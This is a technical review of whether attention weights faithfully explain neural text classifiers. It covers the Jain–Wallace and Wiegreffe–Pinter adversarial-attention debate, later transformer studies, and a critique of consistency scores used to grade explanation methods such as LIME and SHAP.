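1. For many texts, weights very different from the model's own give the same prediction.
2. Weights that give the same prediction are equally good explanations of it.
3. Explanations that hold different words responsible can't all be right.

The model's own attention weights therefore don't reliably show which words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the underlying requirement exclusivity, meaning that a prediction should have only one attention-based explanation, or a few closely related ones.

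Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the second premise because attention weights depend on the rest of the model: the parameters that compute them are trained jointly with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that any model would produce those weights. Jain and Wallace grant that the attention module might assign them a low probability.

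This is a good reply to the claim that the alternative heat map explains the model's behaviour equally well, but a weaker one to the causal point. If replacing the weights leaves the prediction unchanged, the original weights weren't necessary for it, even if the model would never produce the replacements.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the third premise, because attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one. Naim and Asher describe a harmless case in which a film review contains several favourable passages and attention to any one of them would be enough. Jain and Wallace reply that a model should then highlight all of them. This defence doesn't fit the review in which attention moved from "waste" to "was", because few people would accept "was" as a second reason for a negative verdict.

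The question-answering examples show how hard it can be to judge an alternative attention distribution. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the search often moved attention to another occurrence of the correct answer. One text reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model can answer correctly by attending to either "garden", but only the second is evidence about Sandra.

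Wiegreffe and Pinter think exclusivity is irrelevant for someone who wants a plausible explanation, but they accept it as a well-defined requirement for someone who wants to know which words led to the prediction.

### Does the classifier need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention contributed to the classifiers' performance. They trained the same recurrent network with all attention weights fixed at equal values and compared its F1 score with that of the ordinary network. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. They argue that if equal weights work just as well, the dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

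Tutek and Šnajder ran a different test, in which they trained the network with ordinary attention and replaced its weights with equal ones afterwards. The table shows the loss of F1 in both experiments:

| Dataset | F1 with attention (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Loss when trained with equal weights | Loss when equal weights replace trained ones (Tutek and Šnajder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.069 | F1 falls to 0 |
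| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.039 | 0.216 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.023 | 0.100 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| AG News articles | 0.964 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Baseball and hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.098 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped AG News and the baseball and hockey posts, and kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case. Dropping AG News seems reasonable because both losses are small. Dropping the baseball and hockey posts seems less reasonable because, although a network can learn that task without attention, one trained with attention loses almost 0.10 without its own attention weights. The two studies used slightly different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can rely on attention even when the task doesn't require it.

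### How much attention varies without an adversary

A high JSD from the search is hard to interpret unless we know how much attention varies across random seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and plotted, for each text, the largest JSD between a base model's attention and the other models' attention.

On film-review sentences, attention was surprisingly similar across seeds. The search therefore found differences well beyond normal variation, which supports Jain and Wallace. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone produced very different attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the search's high JSDs less impressive there.

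The point about the search is fair, but this instability is still a problem for anyone who uses the heat maps, as in the other seed studies.

### Training a whole model to diverge

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main experiment addresses their own objection that no model had produced the alternative weights. They trained a second network to imitate a base model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

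TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(adversary's attention, base model's attention)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. The same parameters have to work for every text, so the adversary can't choose weights separately for each one. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the adversary with the best F1 among those with a mean JSD above 0.4. Their appendix also gives results for λ = 0.001, which usually pushed attention further away:

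| Dataset | Base F1 | Highlighted adversary: JSD | F1 | λ = 0.001: JSD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.646 | 0.690 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.481 | 0.942 | 0.576 | 0.938 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.514 | 0.823 | 0.623 | 0.815 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.405 | 0.906 | 0.615 | 0.905 |

The highlighted adversaries classify texts about as well as the base models. Their JSDs are below the maximum, but the limits derived earlier imply a mean attention TVD of at least 0.58 on IMDB and at least 0.74 on film-review sentences, so more than half the attention weight is on different words. On IMDB, the JSD can rise to 0.615 with no loss of F1. The larger λ causes a substantial loss of F1 only on the diabetes records.

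This is better evidence for Jain and Wallace's first premise than their own search, because a working model produces the alternative attention. But as with retrained pairs, it doesn't show that the base model's attention is unfaithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plot the adversaries' attention distance (mean JSD) on the horizontal axis and their prediction distance (mean TVD) on the vertical axis. Varying λ traces a curve for each dataset. If the curve is convex, starting flat and rising later, attention can change a lot before the predictions change much. If it is concave, even a small change in attention comes with a large change in the predictions.

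Most of the curves are convex, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept as support for the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. The curve for positive diabetes records is nearly concave, which matches the exception Jain and Wallace found. On film-review sentences, attention distance can increase almost without limit without further changing the predictions, and the network with equal weights does even better than the trained adversaries.

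Jain and Wallace's per-text results lie far below the curves, with larger attention distances for smaller prediction distances. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search greatly exaggerates how easily attention can be manipulated. But part of the gap comes from the second network's error in imitating the base model's predictions. Even with λ = 0, when imitation is its only objective, its mean prediction TVD is between 0.008 and 0.032. The per-text search avoids this error because it reuses the base model's parameters.

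### Attention as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversaries' attention was as informative as the original. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, with no information about its neighbours, and combined the results using attention weights from another model. If the weights highlight words that are informative in themselves, the simple network should do well. The table gives its F1 score with each set of weights:

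| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The base model's weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets, and on both sets of film reviews they were worse than equal weights. On the fourth dataset, anaemia, Wiegreffe and Pinter think that a few informative words made it hard for the adversary to shift attention to unhelpful ones.

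These adversaries were trained with λ = 0.001, and their attention is further from the base model's than the highlighted adversaries' attention is. The test therefore doesn't show that an adversary with a JSD of about 0.4 would be a poor guide. The diabetes adversary had also become a worse classifier.

Even so, the large losses on film reviews show that the two heat maps aren't equally informative about individual words. The adversary's attention may still be faithful to how the adversary makes its predictions, even though it guides another model poorly. The adversary's encoder could have learned to store the review's sentiment in the hidden state for "of". Attending to "of" would then work in the original network but fail in one that receives only the word itself.

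Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide some evidence for this. They measured how much information each hidden state carried about the model's output. When they trained a recurrent network to keep its predictions but change its attention, the larger weights still tended to go to the more informative hidden states. This network's attention could therefore reflect the importance of its hidden states reasonably well but still be misleading about the input words at the same positions.

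### A different explanation or a false one

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the trained-adversary experiment but drew few conclusions from it, because a high JSD can result from either an alternative explanation or a false one. If the original attention is entirely on "brilliant", shifting it all to either "moving" or "of" gives the maximum JSD of 0.693. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which words are relevant. Tutek and Šnajder suggest using texts in which people have marked the relevant words, but comparing attention with those marks directly tests only whether an explanation is plausible.

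They also object to training an adversary on the base model's predictions instead of the correct labels. The adversary then has to copy the base model's mistakes, which may push it to rely on the same patterns in the data and so to have similar attention. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much attention can differ between two equally accurate models.

Their own approach keeps the hidden states closer to the words. One version penalises the distance between each word's vector and its hidden state. On IMDB, this lowered F1 only from 0.883 to 0.871, but shuffling the attention weights now reduced F1 by 0.433 instead of 0.134. Fewer alternative weights fit the same predictions, so the exclusivity argument is weaker against this model. The remaining weights could still be misleading.

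### Would top-k Jaccard give the same result?

The conclusions would partly hold if the experiments measured Jaccard distance on the top tokens instead of JSD. A JSD of 0.65 implies a TVD of at least 0.94, so the two distributions share at most 6% of their weight. If "waste" had 50% of the attention in the original heat map, it could have at most 6% in the alternative. A user would notice that difference, and Jaccard distance on the top one or two words would usually be large.

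Comparing the top 20% of tokens could give a very different result. Suppose the search moved 99% of the attention in a 179-token review to "was" and reduced every other weight to 1% of its original value. The JSD would be about 0.67. But the other words would keep their order, so the top 20% before and after the change would share 35 of their 36 tokens, and the Jaccard distance would be only 0.05.

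The trained adversaries are harder to judge because their JSDs are lower. Suppose two models each put 0.4 on "brilliant" and spread the rest evenly over 20 other words, with no overlap between the two sets. Their JSD is 0.42, about the same as that of the highlighted IMDB adversary, even though "brilliant" is the only dark word in both heat maps. Reporting the Jaccard distance between the top k words, for a few small values of k, would show whether the adversaries' most visible words had changed.

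Jaccard distance would be a poor objective for the search. When attention is dense, tiny changes to the weights can replace the whole top set, as in the earlier ten-token example. These changes would barely affect most predictions, so the search would succeed without showing anything important about the explanation.

### What is known about transformers

All the experiments above used recurrent networks or simpler encoders with a single layer of attention. Transformers have many attention layers, and extra layers give a network more opportunities to mix information between words. Tutek and Šnajder saw a possible effect of this in preliminary tests with deeper recurrent networks. Shuffling the attention weights on IMDB lowered F1 by 0.134 with one recurrent layer, 0.038 with two and 0.014 with three.

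In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) repeated the adversarial experiments with recurrent networks and transformers on three text-classification datasets. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept the base model's parameters and optimised the attention weights to be different, but not when they trained a new model to have different attention. They infer that the new model moves information to other hidden states. This probably also explains why Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries were poor guides.

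Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influence each hidden state, using an entropy scaled from 0 to 1, where higher values mean the influence is more spread out. The transformers averaged 0.76 on IMDB, 0.73 on film-review sentences and 0.48 on newsgroup posts, so many words contribute to any one word's hidden state. When attention was made sparser, the importance of the input words became more spread out.

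The earlier results on identifiability are also relevant to transformers, but there is reason to doubt Naim and Asher's claim that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models have the same efficient attention as the original model. A classifier's prediction can stay the same even if the output of its attention layer changes, so the efficient weights need not match. Naim and Asher's appendix reports weighted Euclidean distances of 0.15 to 0.70 between these weights, which are hard to attribute to rounding. The experiments also used Wiegreffe and Pinter's architecture rather than full transformers.

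Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention inside pretrained language models by adding a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head. At a distance of five tokens, attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%. The intervention had no measurable benefit in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA-3.2 models, and it had mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. It may have harmed the larger LLaMA model, though that result comes from only two seeds.

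Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through their hidden states rather than the attention they receive. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they tested a modest, uniform change and didn't check how much attention had moved at longer distances. An adversarial search for the largest change that preserves each prediction could find much larger changes.

Whether attention picks out important words also seems to vary between language models. *ICE* (2026) compares explanations with random ones, so a win rate below 50% is worse than chance. Attention's win rate was 94.9% for a Qwen model on IMDB but only 15.8% for GPT-2 on French text.

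Some recent reviews nevertheless apply the 2019 result to transformers with little qualification. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes it to show that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, but Jain and Wallace showed only that the prediction stayed the same, and only in recurrent networks. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) likewise treats their adversarial weights as fundamentally undermining raw attention as a causal explanation.

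*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a model's output doesn't uniquely determine its attention. It names two methods that have become standard for transformers. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which represents information that bypasses attention, and multiplies the results across layers. Relevance propagation traces the prediction score back through the whole network, including the attention layers. Rollout depends entirely on the raw attention weights, so changing them can change its result even when the output stays the same.

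## Using attention distance to grade explanation methods

Attention can also serve as the standard for judging other explanation methods. Researchers need such a standard because no ground truth exists for explanations, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues point out in *Unifying VXAI* (2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluation metrics. Mersha and colleagues use the distance between two retrained models' attention as their standard. They reason that if two models attend to a text similarly, a good method should also explain them similarly.

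### The consistency score step by step

The score works as follows:

1. Train two models with the same architecture but different seeds, and run both on the same text.
2. Average each model's attention weights over all its layers.
3. Compute the distance between the two averages.
4. Apply an explanation method, such as LIME, to both models and compute the distance between the two sets of word scores.
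5. Repeat this for every text, then compute Spearman's rho between the attention distances and the explanation distances.

Rho uses only ranks, so the two kinds of distance can be on different scales. The table shows made-up distances for five texts. Methods X and Y are imaginary.

| Text | Attention | LIME | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.001 |
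| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| Rho with attention | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The texts rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by attention distance and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 by LIME distance. Without ties, rho is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts. The two ranks differ by one for four of the texts, so LIME's rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

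### The reported scores

Mersha and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained transformers, from TinyBERT (14.5 million parameters) to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge, on IMDB film reviews and on tweets. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, report the same score for a slightly different set of methods, including Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients. Each range in the table covers the five models:

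| Method | Consistency, reviews | Consistency, tweets | Human agreement, reviews | Human agreement, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.07–0.17 | 0.06–0.21 |
| LIME | 0.97–0.99 | 0.76–0.96 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.47–0.91 |
| SHAP | 0.90–0.98 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.41–0.66 | 0.52–0.73 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.94–0.99 | 0.86–0.97 | 0.20–0.64 | 0.37–0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.06–0.37 | 0.10–0.41 |
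| Grad-CAM | −0.96 to −0.97 | −0.83 to −0.93 | 0.14–0.65 | 0.26–0.59 |

Attention scores 0.9999 for every model and dataset, while LIME's scores run from 0.757 to 0.990. (For SHAP on tweets, both papers print one value as 0.09324, but the discussion in the second gives it as 0.9324.)

Human agreement measures how highly a method ranks the words that three machine-learning experts marked as important in 100 texts per dataset, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Among the methods other than Grad-CAM, attention had the lowest agreement in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and the second lowest in the other four.

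### Attention graded against itself

Attention's near-perfect score follows from the definition. When the explanation is the attention itself, steps 3 and 4 compute the same distance, so the two lists are identical and rho is 1. The reported 0.9999 is slightly lower, perhaps because the visualisation combines layers or heads differently. On 100 texts, that score would mean about eight pairs of neighbouring texts had swapped places in one of the lists.

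Mersha and colleagues interpret the score as showing that attention gives "identical explanations" regardless of model size or text length. But attention would score 1 even if two models attended to completely different words in many of the texts, so the score is no evidence that attention is stable across seeds. Attention rollout uses the same weights, so it would also have an unfair advantage.

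The circularity affects the overall ranking only modestly. Mersha and colleagues combine four scores with equal weights, and attention still comes last. For TinyBERT on film reviews, attention averages 0.58 and LIME 0.89. Without the consistency score, the averages would be 0.44 and 0.86, so including it narrows the gap from 0.42 to 0.31.

Mersha and colleagues nevertheless recommend attention where stability and reliability matter most. Their other reason is its robustness score, which measures the average change in a word's score after small edits to the text. Lower is better, and attention scores between 0.0020 and 0.0073 on film reviews, compared with up to 0.91 for relevance propagation. But if attention weights sum to 1, the average change on a 200-token review can't exceed 0.01, even if all the attention moves to different tokens. A score of 0.0073 on such a review would mean a TVD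 of 0.73. Attention's low scores may therefore reflect the small size of its weights more than their stability.

### What a high score leaves open

For methods other than attention, the score isn't circular but is still hard to interpret. A high rho doesn't show that either distance is small. In the made-up example, Method X scores 1 although its explanations of the two models differ greatly on every text. Method Y gives nearly identical explanations but scores only 0.6, because its tiny differences rank the texts in a different order than the attention distances do. A program that ignored the models and always highlighted the adjectives would have a distance of 0 on every text, which would leave rho undefined.

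A method can also have a high rho without highlighting the same words as attention. On film reviews with DeBERTa-xlarge, LIME's consistency score is 0.99, but its human agreement is 0.97 and attention's is 0.07, so the two must rank the words very differently.

Text length could produce a high score even when attention and the explanation have nothing to do with each other. Suppose both models' attention weights are exponential random numbers, rescaled to sum to 1, and so are both models' explanation scores. The expected Euclidean distance depends on the number of tokens:

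| Tokens | Typical distance, attention | Typical distance, explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 320 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Rho over these five texts would usually be 0.9 or more, even though every score is noise. Random fluctuations matter less on long texts, which would fit the fact that every method except attention scores further from zero on film reviews than on tweets.

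Length could also account for Grad-CAM's strange results. Mersha and colleagues call them significantly inconsistent, but explanations that varied at random should have a rho near 0. A rho of −0.97 means that Grad-CAM's explanations differ least on the texts where attention differs most. This would happen if Grad-CAM's scores didn't shrink as texts got longer, because the Euclidean distance between its explanations would then grow with length while the distance between attention weights fell. More simply, the calculation may have used cosine similarity for one list and a distance for the other, which would reverse the sign.

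Both papers leave the choice of distance open, naming cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as options. These can rank texts in opposite orders. In the earlier example of two models that each attend evenly to 100 tokens, with none in common, the Euclidean distance is 0.14 but the cosine distance is 1. If one model instead gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the Euclidean distance rises to 0.28 but the cosine distance falls to 0.04. Cosine distance would remove most of the effect of length in the random example, because it averages about 0.5 at every length.

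Averaging over layers can also hide a large difference in a single layer and so change which texts appear to have similar attention.

To test for a length effect, one could pair each text's attention distance with the explanation distance from a different text of the same length. If rho stayed high, the score would mostly reflect length.

Even a score free of these problems would depend on the assumption that attention distance measures how differently two models reason. Suppose two models rely on the same words, but their attention weights differ in ways that don't affect the output. A faithful method would give them similar explanations, which would lower the method's score. A low rho could therefore mean that the explanation method is poor or that attention is a poor guide to the models' reasoning.

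### Activations as the yardstick

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier version of the score, called rationale consistency. They also correlated two lists of distances with Spearman's rho, but their reference was the distance between the models' activations, the numbers output by each layer's units. They tested CNNs, LSTMs and BERT on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences.

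Comparing activations instead of attention avoids the circularity, because an attention heat map would have to match something other than itself. It also works for networks without attention. Activations are closer to what a model computes because they include the effects of value vectors and of the layers between attention layers. If a difference in attention cancels out in a head's output, it doesn't affect later activations. But a distance between activations still includes all the differences between two models, even ones that don't affect the prediction, and averaging over layers and units can hide differences, just as averaging attention can.

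Atanasova and colleagues explained the correct label for both models, even if one of them predicted something else. This prevents two explanations from differing only because one is for "positive" and the other for "negative". They also included a baseline that gives words random scores:

| Method | BERT, sentence pairs | BERT, film reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
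| Random scores | −0.004 | −0.035 | 0.003 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.519 | 0.269 | 0.110 | 0.584 |
| Occlusion (removing one word at a time) | 0.215 | 0.341 | 0.255 | 0.528 |
| Gradients | 0.297 | 0.405 | 0.289 | 0.583 |

LIME scores only 0.110 for BERT on tweets, whereas Mersha and colleagues report 0.843 for the same size of BERT on tweets from the same source. The studies differ in more than the yardstick, so the gap doesn't show which is better, but it does show that a rho of 0.8 in one can't be compared with a rho of 0.8 in the other. (The film-review results are even less comparable, because Atanasova and colleagues used a separate collection of about 1,800 reviews.)

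On film reviews, random scores reach a rho of 0.426 for the CNN, so LIME's 0.584 is less impressive than it would seem without this baseline. Text length is a possible cause. It would have less effect on BERT, because BERT reads at most 512 tokens of reviews that average 835, and on the LSTM, because the researchers used only its final output. But random scores have a rho near 0 for the CNN on both sets of shorter texts, so length may not be the whole explanation.

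Random baselines also matter when measuring an explanation's agreement with humans. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, random scores reached an average precision of 0.573 on tweets, where annotators had marked about half the tokens, but only 0.079 on film reviews, where they had marked about 7%. Mersha and colleagues' tables have no random baseline, so it is unclear whether attention's low agreement with humans is better or worse than chance.

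Atanasova and colleagues added untrained models so that some pairs would differ greatly. Retrained pairs alone might all be so similar that the score would depend on tiny differences. But if one computes a single correlation over all the pairs, a method could score well just by giving trained and untrained models different explanations. If half the comparisons involve an untrained model and have larger distances than the rest on both measures, rho would be about 0.75 even with no relationship between the two measures within either half. Computing rho separately for each pair of models and then averaging would avoid this.

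### Measuring stability without a yardstick

To test whether retraining changes an explanation, one can compare the explanations directly. *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, did this for 100 classifiers of French news articles. The classifiers differed only in the seed and had no significant differences in accuracy, and the comparison used texts for which all 100 predicted the same class. The paper measured how well each model's explanation correlated with the average explanation of other models, a measure that Loncour and colleagues later used.

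Bogaert and colleagues criticise an earlier study for comparing only two seeds without checking that the models were equally accurate or made the same predictions. The consistency score has similar weaknesses, since it is defined for a single pair of models whose predictions may differ. With 100 models, researchers can also calculate a confidence interval for the average correlation.

Their results depended heavily on which parts of a model were trained. On one 51-word text, they took the seven words with the highest relevance from each model. When training changed only the final layers, the top sevens of the 100 models contained only ten different words in total. When training also changed the encoder, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

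The correlation ignores differences in scale. The earlier pair of ten-word heat maps give "brilliant" weights of 0.91 and 0.19 and divide the rest equally among the other words, so their correlation is 1 even though their TVD is 0.72. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the spread of each word's scores. A method can also look stable because it favors certain positions in the text, and *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports that plain gradients had the strongest position preferences in most of its tests.

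The 2026 position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* gives another reason not to judge other explanation methods by the stability of one. It compares three image classifiers that detect disease in chest X-rays almost equally well. InceptionV3 is the most stable under LayerCAM, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.777 between heat maps, but under Grad-CAM++ its score is 17.3% lower and DenseNet201 ranks first. The paper recommends checking stability with several methods or limiting the claim to the method tested. For attention, this means a small distance between two models' attention weights is evidence about the stability of their attention maps, but LIME or SHAP explanations of the same models may be much less stable.
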